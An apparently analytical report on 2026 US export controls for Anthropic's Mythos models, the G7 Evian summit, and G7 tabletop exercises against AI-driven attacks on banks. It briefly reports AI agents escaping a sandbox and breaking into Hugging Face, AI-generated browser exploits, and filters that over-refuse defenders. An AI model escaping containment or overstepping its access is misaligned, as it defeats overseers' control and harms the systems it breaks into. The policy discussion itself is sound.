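On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 without a licence to "certain trusted partners". This arrangement was separate from the plan discussed at Evian, despite the phrase "trusted partners". Lutnick listed the partners in an annex to the letter, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

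Four days later Lutnick announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
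| 1 July | Approved US organisations, while foreign partners waited | The public, worldwide |

After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a bank in Paris, but it wrote that it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on expanding access to foreign Glasswing members. The US government still had influence over who got access next.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the US government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no similar commitments to other G7 governments. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced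 AI models*).

The return of Fable 5 did little to help banks search their own code for flaws. Its filters block most requests to find vulnerabilities, including many from defenders, because the model has no way to identify who is asking. Anthropic passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams can apply for three levels of access. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. By the start of December the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was open to vetted organisations at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million produced, about a third of April's price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions no nationality test. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse, which may trouble a bank whose data includes unrepaired code. The company is preparing a system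 to run these checks on the customer's own infrastructure.

In eight months, a closed group had become one that foreign banks could at least apply to join. Anthropic still decides which applicants to approve, and the US government has shown that it can overrule the company.

### The case for keeping access narrow

Misuse is the most obvious danger, since each new user might misuse the model or lose a password to someone who would. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it wrote that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other company had either. A week later it released Fable 5 with filters it considered strong enough, but the government disagreed within three days.

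A competitor could also copy the model without breaking into Anthropic's computers, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of using it. The more customers Anthropic has, the more accounts a competitor could use to try distillation.

These are good reasons to vet users, but weak reasons to choose them by nationality. The June order shut out Japan's largest banks, which have big security departments and strict supervisors, while a careless American start-up was legally free to use the public model. The best defence of a nationality rule is that American authorities can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. That might justify extra checks on a French bank, but it hardly justifies treating France the same as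 Russia.

Restricting access also gives software makers time to patch, which was Anthropic's original reason for Glasswing and probably its strongest. But this works only if the makers keep up with the findings, and in September the public ledger still listed just a tiny fraction of them as fixed.

### The case for wider access

Supporters of wider access see the same danger but argue that many more defenders need the model. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had roughly 200 members. If a Canadian bank can't search its own 30-year-old payment program for flaws, no Glasswing member will do it for the bank.

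Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the leaders at Evian that sharing was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because "our financial systems are interconnected", The National reported. The American banks with access could still run short of cash if an attack stopped payments from a European bank that never had the chance to look for the flaw. An American official could reply that helping ten more banks isn't worth much if one of them leaks the access. Whether that's right depends on how well the banks are vetted, and neither side has published evidence about the vetting.

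Nagel, the Bundesbank president, made the fairness argument in April, when he warned of "competitive distortions". A bank that can find its flaws first may suffer fewer outages and win customers from one that can't. This matters to the banks, but it is a weaker reason than the others for releasing a dangerous model. If access has to be limited, it makes more sense to give it to the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, even if their competitors complain.

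Macron's worry about depending on one government is harder to answer. Before June, a European bank might have dismissed it as theoretical. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile. A bank can't easily build its defences on a tool that may suddenly become unavailable, and buying from several companies doesn't help much if all of them are American. The EU plans to build its own large computing centres, but these will not quickly produce a European equivalent of Mythos. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, conceded at Evian that Europe had to catch up.

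### How long can restriction help?

No government can switch off an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. European banks and criminals alike could use such a model without the US government's permission. The developer can't withdraw copies or watch what people do with them, and users can often remove the safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

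In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened after July.

Six to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would end between early October and early November 2026. By this simple count, the head start was over by the time Anthropic expanded its verification programme, or soon after.

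Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models may last longer, because it was an unusually big jump. AISI's comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. In June, GLM-5.2 had only matched Opus 4.6 on tests of single skills and the older Opus 4.5 in the simulated company network. Opus 4.6 itself was poor at building exploits. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models keep following the old trend with the same lag, they will need those seven months on top of that lag, and will reach Mythos Preview's level in May or June 2027. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, which gives a similar range.

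Attackers don't have to wait for full parity, though. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. The fixes showed the model where to look, so it didn't have to find new flaws.

Even a six-month head start is useful to a software maker that spends it repairing its most widely used products, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far when it concluded in June that progress in open-weight models made the argument over access pointless. But only those with access can use the head start to search their own systems. A bank that spent the summer waiting for Mythos could not do this, and by autumn it faced attackers who could download a capable model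 for free.

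## Did the Evian summit in June deliver concrete measures?

The G7 leaders published no concrete measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks at Evian, where they met from 15 to 17 June 2026. Katayama had said in May that the members would develop such measures "toward the Summit". In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued on the last day, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing AI. They also asked the CEG to share information and identify best practices, work the ministers had already announced in Paris. Macron said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to build a platform for cooperation on frontier AI, but the statement doesn't mention one.

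### The leaders' text beside the May communiqué

The AI passage is one paragraph in a statement mostly about energy and trade imbalances. It has three sentences on AI and one on quantum technologies. The table compares this passage with the cybersecurity and AI paragraphs of the ministers' communiqué.

| Subject | Ministers and governors, 19 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping AI's cyber risks and opportunities | CEG "is undertaking additional efforts" | Not mentioned |
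| Sharing information and identifying best practices | CEG to do so "where appropriate" | CEG to do so "as appropriate" |
| Talks on AI in finance | Among experts from central banks, ministries, supervisors and global financial institutions | Ministers and governors, with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Not mentioned | Encouraged to talk more with other institutions in G7 groups |
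| Joint response to cyber incidents | "committed to take actions" | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for the work on frontier AI | None | None |
| Published result | AI dashboard in November | None |

The sentence about the CEG is nearly a copy. The change from "where appropriate" to "as appropriate" makes no practical difference.

The leaders left out the mapping of risks and opportunities, the only one of the three tasks that the ministers had not qualified. They probably didn't cancel it, since the CEG had already begun and didn't need to be asked again. But they didn't ask to see the map or say what should happen once it was finished.

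The leaders built on the expert talks that the ministers had welcomed in May by asking the ministers and governors to hold the talks themselves and to include technology companies. They probably used "global financial institutions" to mean large banks and insurers, because elsewhere in the statement they call the IMF and the development banks "international financial institutions".

Adding technology companies is the most useful change. If Anthropic or OpenAI met with the finance ministers, the ministers could ask how much warning banks would get before the next powerful model came out. However, the leaders asked the ministers only to "further discuss" opportunities and risks, and one meeting would satisfy that. iTnews reported that the leaders would task officials with "assessing" the effects of frontier models on financial stability, which is stronger than what the leaders wrote because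 an assessment, unlike a discussion, normally ends with findings.

The sentence on cybersecurity agencies addresses a gap, since the agencies' declaration in May did not mention banks or the CEG. But the leaders only "encourage" this dialogue, and their reference to "existing G7 groups" suggests they didn't want a new joint body.

The leaders' statement also has somewhat wider support than the May text on cyber risk, which only the G7 members had agreed. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' statement, including its AI passage. Brazil and India took part in the summit but are not among the statement's supporters.

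None of this amounts to the "concrete measures" Katayama had described. The leaders set no target for how quickly banks should install urgent patches and published no guidance or common criteria for deciding which flaws to fix first. They gave the CEG no date for reporting back. The earlier commitments still stood, but the leaders wrote less about cyber risk than their finance ministers had.

### What was in the draft?

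Journalists had seen a draft of the statement by the first day of the summit. GMT8 Press' *G7 plans to discuss AI and financial risks and strengthen regulatory coordination* (2026), which relays foreign media reports, quotes the draft's promise to "further discuss the new opportunities and potential risks" of AI, especially in finance. It adds that the draft largely avoided controversial issues.

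Briefs' *A Draft G7 Statement Just Singled Out AI As A Risk* (2026) presented the same draft as a warning. The newsletter reported that finance ministers and central bankers planned to discuss AI tools that can find weak spots in banks' systems, and cautioned that the wording could still change. The central promise hardly changed in the final text, which has "emerging" where GMT8 Press quoted "new", a difference that may just be due to translation.

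Officials had therefore already settled on a discussion when the leaders had lunch with the heads of the AI companies on 17 June. A last-minute quarrel at Evian is unlikely to explain why the statement was so weak, though an earlier draft may have been stronger and some member may have objected to it. The US order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models came on the Friday before the summit, so officials had only a weekend to respond to it in the text.

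### Did the other statements cover AI security?

Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* that the leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements. They covered growth, geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, development partnerships, critical minerals, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and children's safety online.

In the geopolitical statement, the G7 (2026) mentioned cybercrime only in connection with North Korea, which it also accused of stealing cryptocurrency. In the *Leaders' Declaration on Tackling Migrant Smuggling* (2026), the G7 wanted online platforms to remove smugglers' content but did not mention AI.

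Bitter, writing for the G7 Research Group, reports that the leaders unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models. This is easy to misread as an agreement to test models such as Mythos by common methods, which would have been the summit's most concrete result for anyone worried about cyberattacks.

The words come from the leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors. The full sentence ends with the purpose, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety", which Bitter leaves out. The leaders wrote that sharing data benefits science and policymaking and that they would support research with others, but they did not promise to share any data. Testing whether a chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to self-harm is important, but it doesn't show whether the same model could break into a bank's payment system.

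The G7's digital ministers had addressed the subject more directly on 29 May, when their declaration recognised that malicious actors could misuse AI in cyberattacks (G7, 2026). They planned talks with the OECD and an international network for evaluating advanced AI, partly to make methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare. Such work could eventually help governments agree on how dangerous a new model is. The leaders did not mention this work in their passage on AI.

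### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts it as only the second time G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville, France, in 2011.

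Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took part. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, also lists Alexandr Wang of Meta, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, and representatives of Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Synthesia (Britain), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India). ABC News also expected the head of Italy's Domyn to attend.

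Every G7 country had a company on the guest list. Bitter sees this as a sign that the other members didn't want to depend on American AI. The list suited a discussion of industrial policy better than one about protecting banks. No bank is among the named guests, and Black Forest Labs and Synthesia are known for generating images and video, not for finding software flaws.

The lunch also covered subjects other than cybersecurity. According to the Policy Center for the New South, these included the deployment of AI, international coordination, job losses and children's safety. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reports that the leaders' talks covered regulation, security and access to the technology.

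The executives wanted different things. Amodei and Hassabis reportedly favoured closer coordination among democracies, easier access to the best models for allies, and tighter export controls on China. Altman preferred a more open international approach based on technical standards and testing. Cohere's head, Aidan Gomez, told ABC News that the company wanted partnerships in all G7 countries that would guarantee "ownership of models, data, and local compute". There are serious arguments for each position, but the companies also had something to gain. Easier access for allies means more customers for Anthropic and Google, and Cohere sells to governments and companies that don't want to rely on American suppliers.

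Macron gave the only detailed official account of what the lunch achieved when he spoke to the press just after it. He said frontier models had to be kept away from authoritarian governments and from people who could threaten cybersecurity. He also said that over the following months a number of democracies would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" to set common standards and share what they learned about security. He added that "this is exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

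The Policy Center for the New South concludes that the meeting created no formal institutional arrangements. This is consistent with Macron's account, since leaders can agree to build a platform without having set it up yet. Macron did not name the participating democracies or say who would run the platform.

As host, Macron knew what people had said at lunch, but he also had good reason to present the summit as a success. Like Katayama in May, he reported an agreement that is missing from the published text. The omission has a simple explanation this time, because officials had drafted the text before the lunch. The leaders probably discussed a platform without anyone rejecting the idea outright, but there is no public evidence that they agreed on what it would do for banks.

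### Passing the work back, or working out of sight?

A sceptic would say that the leaders returned the problem to the ministers who had sent it to them. They asked the ministers to discuss the subject further and gave the CEG two tasks it already had, but did not adopt the measures Katayama had expected.

The leaders were more specific about other problems at the same summit. They told ministers to set up a network of ports against drug trafficking and write a plan against traffickers' infiltration of public and private institutions, both by November 2026, according to The Standard's *G7 leaders launch ports network to curb global drug trafficking*. On critical minerals, they aimed to reduce their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to below 60 percent by 2030. Even in their call on children's safety, they asked ministers to assess progress by the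 end of the year.

A defender of the G7 would answer that an informal group with no staff or legal powers mostly works through requests like these. The leaders tell officials what matters, and the officials exchange information that they can't publish, such as details of unpatched flaws. A request from presidents and prime ministers may also help the CEG get time and attention from busy national authorities. The month between Paris and Evian was also very short by the CEG's usual standards.

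The need for secrecy doesn't explain why the leaders set no deadline, though. They could have asked the CEG for a confidential report by October without revealing any flaws. Secrecy also doesn't explain why they endorsed no general guidance. Japan's Financial Services Agency had already published advice on how to choose which systems to patch first, and that advice did not help attackers.

The sceptical reading therefore fits the published text better. The other reading may still be right about what officials did in private, which a public statement cannot confirm or rule out. But if officials had prepared measures for Evian, the leaders would probably have welcomed them at least in general terms, as the ministers welcomed the quantum report in May.

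IDDRI, a French sustainable development think tank, reached a similar conclusion about the summit as a whole. It found that "the objective of convergence took precedence over the ambition for concrete results", but credited France with keeping the group together and creating opportunities to coordinate, including on digital technology. A short request for more talks suited that approach because it didn't require the United States to limit its AI companies or the other members to give up their demands for access.

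### Do G7 members keep such promises?

The G7 Research Group gives the members high marks for keeping their digital commitments. Its latest results, in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), cover 20 of the 148 commitments made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. They are based on public information about what each member did up to 1 June 2026.

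A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers average the scores of the seven countries and the EU, then convert the result to a percentage, with −1 as 0 percent, 0 as 50 percent and +1 as 100 percent. On the promise to promote security measures that can withstand quantum computers, for example, six members scored +1 and France and Japan scored 0, for an average of 0.75, or 88 percent.

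| Digital commitment made in 2025 | By December 2025 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promote investment in quantum technology | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Help poorer countries close digital divides | 94 percent | 94 percent |
| Help small firms adopt AI | 75 percent | 88 percent |
| Promote quantum-resilient security | 63 percent | 88 percent |
| Support training for quantum jobs | 88 percent | 88 percent |
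| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 81 percent | 88 percent |

These six average 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for all 20 commitments. The quantum security promise is the closest to the CEG's work on AI, and its score rose the most after December. This suggests that a G7 commitment with little progress in its first six months may still be carried out later.

Most of these promises are to "promote" or "support" something, and a government with one suitable programme can get full marks, so a score of 91 percent does not mean that the members finished 91 percent of the work. The score also doesn't measure whether any computer system became safer. The lowest of the 20 scores, 31 percent, went to a much more specific promise, to produce a roadmap with minimum criteria for critical minerals markets. This is only one case, but it suggests that high scores on vague promises are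 a poor guide to how members will do on specific ones.

Over the longer term, the record is less impressive. G7 leaders have made 332 commitments on digital technology, including 70 in 2025 alone, according to Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. The research group has assessed only 22 of them. Scott's *G7 France* puts average compliance with those 22 at 74 percent, slightly below the G7's overall average of 78 percent. Britain leads with 90 percent, the United States has 76 percent and Italy is last with 51 percent. The 74 percent figure is probably approximate, because the eight members' scores average almost 77 percent.

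The group also graded the Evian summit, using a different method. Before the summit, its analysts wrote goals in the style of a G7 text, and afterwards they looked for matching passages in the leaders' published texts. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the digital economy a B−, or 72 percent, and the goal of strengthening cooperation on AI risks a B. The only matches the analysts quote for that goal are two sentences from the growth statement: the request for more discussion and the encouragement to cybersecurity agencies.

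That grade shows that the leaders wrote about the subject, but not that anyone had acted on it. The analysts also gave the request for more discussion a C− under a goal on retraining workers, because the leaders had mentioned labour markets in the same sentence.

If the research group later checks whether members complied with the AI passage, the ministers could earn full marks for the discussion just by holding one meeting. The researchers also rely on public information, so they could not give credit for a confidential warning that reached a bank in time.

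## What did the G7 do after the summit, and what can rehearsed attacks show?

The finance track's most specific step after Evian was a plan for tabletop exercises on cyberattacks by people who use frontier AI. In these exercises, officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without touching live systems. Katayama announced the plan on 16 October 2026, the day after the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok. The CEG had finished a similar exercise in May, but it has published almost nothing about what went wrong.

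### How officials rehearse an attack that crosses borders

Planners usually start with what they want to find out, such as how long a warning from Germany takes to reach Tokyo. They then invent an attack that will force officials to send that warning. A few controllers know the whole scenario. The players are the officials who would handle a real crisis, and they learn about the attack only from messages the controllers send at fixed times.

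The table shows part of an invented exercise about a payment program that a company in Munich makes and banks in several countries use.

| Time | Message from the controllers | Who receives it | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A Frankfurt bank can't send payments and doesn't know why | BaFin and the Bundesbank | Whether to tell anyone abroad yet |
| 10:00 | The program's maker has found an intruder's exploit and needs two days to write a patch | The BSI, which informs BaFin | Which facts can go to Tokyo and Washington |
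| 10:30 | Two Tokyo banks report the same fault | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Whether to tell other banks to disconnect the program |
| 11:15 | A fake video shows a bank's chief executive announcing its collapse | Press offices in every country | Who answers, and in what words |
| 13:00 | A healthy bank is running short of cash because of the missing payments | Central banks | How much to lend, and against what security |

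The controllers send the 10:00 message only to Germany. Suppose the Japanese agency hears about the exploit at 11:40, 100 minutes later. Observers in both countries have logged every call, so they can account for the delay. BaFin spent 60 minutes getting the BSI's permission to pass the notice on, 25 minutes looking for a current phone number and 15 minutes writing the message. Agreeing in advance which facts may be shared abroad would therefore save more time than a better phone list.

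The players discuss the exercise together while they still remember it. The organisers then write a review and make someone responsible for fixing each problem. A later exercise should recreate the same situation to check that the fix worked. Otherwise the same problem, such as an outdated phone number, may appear in one review after another.

### The exercises of 2024 and 2026

The G7 has rehearsed attacks like this for years. In 2019 the Banque de France organised an exercise in which malware infected a technical component used by many financial firms, a scenario close to what worries officials about frontier AI. Finance ministers and central bank chiefs played themselves in another exercise when Janet Yellen was US Treasury Secretary, according to Bloomberg's *G-7 Runs Cyber-Security Exercise as Financial Threats Climb*. Including them helps because some crisis decisions are too big for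 their officials to make.

The CEG held its next big exercise on 17 April 2024. Twenty-three financial authorities and some private companies took part, according to the ECB's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024). They had to respond to a simulated large attack on financial firms and market infrastructures (the systems that settle payments and trades) in all G7 jurisdictions. The ECB described the exercise's aims but gave no findings.

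The 2026 exercise, which ended on 18 May, again simulated a large attack on all G7 jurisdictions. The players tested improvements to incident response, recovery and communication with the public that the group had identified in earlier exercises and workshops, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part. The group's announcement does not mention private companies this time. If none took part, officials had to guess how banks would behave, for example whether they would stop paying a bank under attack.

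It is unclear from the public accounts whether the fictional attackers used AI. In their accounts, the G7 Cyber Expert Group and the Banque de France mention AI only in lists of publications. An exercise with this many authorities normally takes months to prepare, so the planners probably wrote most of the scenario before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, though they could have added a late message about it.

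For much of an exercise, it would make no difference whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. A finance ministry that sees payments have stopped needs the same phone numbers either way. AI would change the scenario if it launched several attacks at once, or if its attacks reached new victims faster than officials could call one another. A planner could replace the single flaw at 10:00 with 30 flaws in 12 products, and the players would have to choose which to deal with first.

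Ivan Odonnat, who oversees financial stability at the Banque de France, said the exercise showed that G7 authorities can share critical information quickly. That may well be true, but the bank did not say how long the sharing took or describe any mistakes. Odonnat also said the lessons would strengthen coordination, but he did not name any. Publishing general lessons would do little to help an attacker, and Britain has published some from its own exercises.

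The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more regularly, but it has not said how often. The last two were about two years apart, so even one a year would be an increase.

### From Evian to Bangkok

MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the leaders at Evian left it to the finance ministers to examine AI's risks to finance. In an interview published by Jiji Press on 2 July, Katayama called for priorities in fixing flaws and named measures against deposit outflows and money laundering as critical areas. She also said she hoped to act as a bridge between the United States and Europe at the finance ministers' meetings.

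Japan's Financial Services Agency was already considering its own drills using advanced AI models at financial institutions, and Katayama said finance might hold them before other industries did. She did not explain what the models would do. They could invent a plausible attack for participants to discuss, which is fairly easy to arrange, or attack a copy of a bank's systems, which would reveal much more but need far more preparation.

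The G20 finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. On the first day, the FSB (2026) published Bailey's warning about frontier AI. The ministers were more positive. They supported investment in AI and said it could improve cyber resilience, but also stressed the need to manage risks, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). All seven G7 countries belong to the G20, but there is little public record of any separate G7 talks in Asheville.

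The G7 and the G20 both met in Bangkok on 15 October, alongside the IMF's annual meetings. Katayama said afterwards that the G20 meeting had been worthwhile because nearly everyone came in person (春夏冬, 2026, *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」*). The ministers had new reasons to discuss cyberattacks. The IMF had published its warning two days earlier, and hackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools had just exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people in attacks on South Korean banks.

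### Three accounts of the Bangkok plan

Reuters gives the clearest account of the plan, and *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) summarises that account for Swedish readers. Katayama told reporters that the G7's deputy finance ministers had discussed tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models and that the ministers had approved the idea. An official at Japan's finance ministry said the exercises would simulate AI-driven attacks and test how financial authorities respond. The authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial firms might take part, depending on the scenario.

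Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that makes the plan sound more ambitious and less settled. According to that report, the ministers were still working on a plan for "simulated AI attacks" against the largest banks, and the exercises could become a counterpart to the capital stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis.

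France, the host, was the most cautious. Its statement, quoted by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, records a discussion of frontier models, cyber risk and "collective preparedness" but does not mention exercises. Radiocor therefore concluded that the statement only partly confirmed the Financial Times' report.

The comparison with stress tests is misleading if taken literally. In a capital stress test, supervisors calculate how much capital each bank would have left after a deep recession, and they may require a bank with a bad result to hold more. A tabletop exercise doesn't produce a capital figure. If the Japanese official is right, the exercises will test the authorities, so no bank can pass or fail. The "attacks" on large banks may just be the scenario that officials respond to.

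The ministers most likely accepted the plan in principle and left their officials to work out the rest. Katayama described a specific decision, an official from her ministry explained its purpose, and the Financial Times had also reported on the idea. This is better evidence than there was in May, when Katayama reported an agreement that the published text did not confirm. But the two people who described the plan in detail both work for the Japanese government, and the short French statement does not mention an approval, though it does not rule one out.

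EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported on 17 October that officials had announced no date for the exercises. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) added that they had not published the length or scenarios either. It expected finance ministries and central banks to take part. The CEG already runs the cross-border exercises, so it would be the obvious organiser of the new ones, but none of these reports names it.

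The scenario writers can now draw on real incidents. Kommersant reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If agents like these got into a bank, there might be no criminal to catch. Officials would urgently need to reach the AI company and find out whether it could stop the agents. A Canadian or Italian supervisor may have no contact at the company and no power to give it orders.

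Countries outside the G7 would have even less influence. The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, complained in Bangkok that only a few countries have the technology, although the whole world could suffer from it. The Netherlands has no seat of its own in the G7, but the ECB supervises its largest banks and took part in the 2024 exercise. A useful scenario could include a Dutch bank, to test whether participants contact the Dutch authorities.

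### What a discussion can test

Exercises are a good way to test whether the right people can reach each other. In November 2013, British banks and authorities rehearsed a cyberattack on the country's wholesale markets in an exercise called Waking Shark II. The Bank of England's review recommended considering a single industry body to coordinate communication during an incident, and reminding banks under two regulators to notify both. Such gaps are easy to fix once noticed, but during a real attack they could leave one regulator uninformed for hours.

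Rehearsals can also test whether officials know their legal powers. At 10:30 in the invented exercise, a Japanese official might suggest ordering every bank to disconnect the payment program. A lawyer in the room would then have to say whether the agency can order this or only request it. If finding the answer takes two hours, the agency can write it into its manual before a real attack. A central bank could likewise establish whether it can lend to a foreign bank's local branch.

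Officials can also practise what to tell the public. When the fake video appears at 11:15, one ministry might say that deposits are safe while another says it is still investigating. Depositors who read both could reasonably suspect the first ministry of hiding something. The press offices can agree in advance on the wording and who speaks first, but an exercise can't show whether frightened depositors would believe them.

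Many firms' written plans need this kind of checking. Sweden's financial regulator looked at 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading platforms, and reported in May that many fell short of DORA, the EU regulation on technology risks. Colliander writes that the weaknesses included plans for continuity, crises and recovery. Staff who talk through a plan for an afternoon can discover problems such as its reliance on a manager who has left.

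### What requires a live test

A tabletop exercise cannot show whether a bank's systems would withstand an attack, because the planners decide in advance whether the attack succeeds. If they write that an intruder reaches the payment system, the players must accept it, even if the bank's real defences would have stopped the intruder at the web server. Likewise, a script in which the intruder fails doesn't show that the real defences would work.

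Promises about recovery have the same weakness. Suppose a bank's representative says at 10:00 that the bank will restore its payment records from a safe copy within four hours, so the other players plan for payments to resume at 14:00. But the bank has 40 terabytes of records and can copy only one terabyte an hour, so restoring them would take 40 hours. The players would have rehearsed a much shorter outage than the bank would face, and they would find out only if someone tried to copy the data.

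The ECB dealt with part of this problem in its 2024 cyber stress test, which assumed that an attack had already damaged the databases of banks' main systems. All 109 banks in the test answered questions about how they would respond. The ECB also made 28 of them carry out a recovery test and provide evidence of the result, which is much more work than a discussion. Such tests have become more relevant since then. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks.

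Threat-led penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a bank's live systems, provide the best evidence about its defences. First, a specialist company studies which groups might attack the bank and how. The hired attackers then spend weeks or months trying to reach agreed targets, such as the payment system. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security team reacts as it would to a real intruder. Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack step by step to see which alarms worked.

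These tests cover one firm at a time, though. The attackers have to stop before they cause serious damage, so they can't disable payments at four banks to see how long Tokyo takes to respond. A bank that keeps them out can't be sure it is safe, because other attackers, or the same ones with more time, might get in. Hired attackers without access to a model like Mythos may also be weaker than the criminals they are imitating.

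The results also go out of date. DORA requires the firms that authorities select to undergo such a test at least every three years. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years. The trend may not last that long, but a bank that passed a test in early 2026 should not keep relying on the result until 2029.

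The two methods would be more useful together. If, for example, hired attackers reached a bank's payment system in nine days without setting off an alarm, and the bank agreed to share the result anonymously, the G7's planners could start their next scenario from there. The players could no longer object that the attack was unrealistic.

### The foreign ministers, and the American presidency

The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Their *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026) touches on cyberattacks in its section on Ukraine, where the ministers welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, through which a group of countries supports Ukraine's civilian cyber resilience. This support doesn't advance the finance ministers' work on frontier AI.

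The US takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. This will change less for the CEG than for most G7 groups, because the US Treasury already co-chairs it. The group's strategy of holding more frequent exercises also doesn't depend on France. But the American plans are still vague. Commenting on the May exercise, senior Treasury official Francis Brooke promised more practical cooperation through the group but mentioned neither AI nor a date for the next exercise (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026).

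As host, the Treasury would be well placed to fill the biggest gap in the Bangkok plan by asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which it has dealt with since the spring, to join an exercise. Canadian or Italian officials could then find out whom to call at each company, and how much the company would tell them before its lawyers or the American government intervened.
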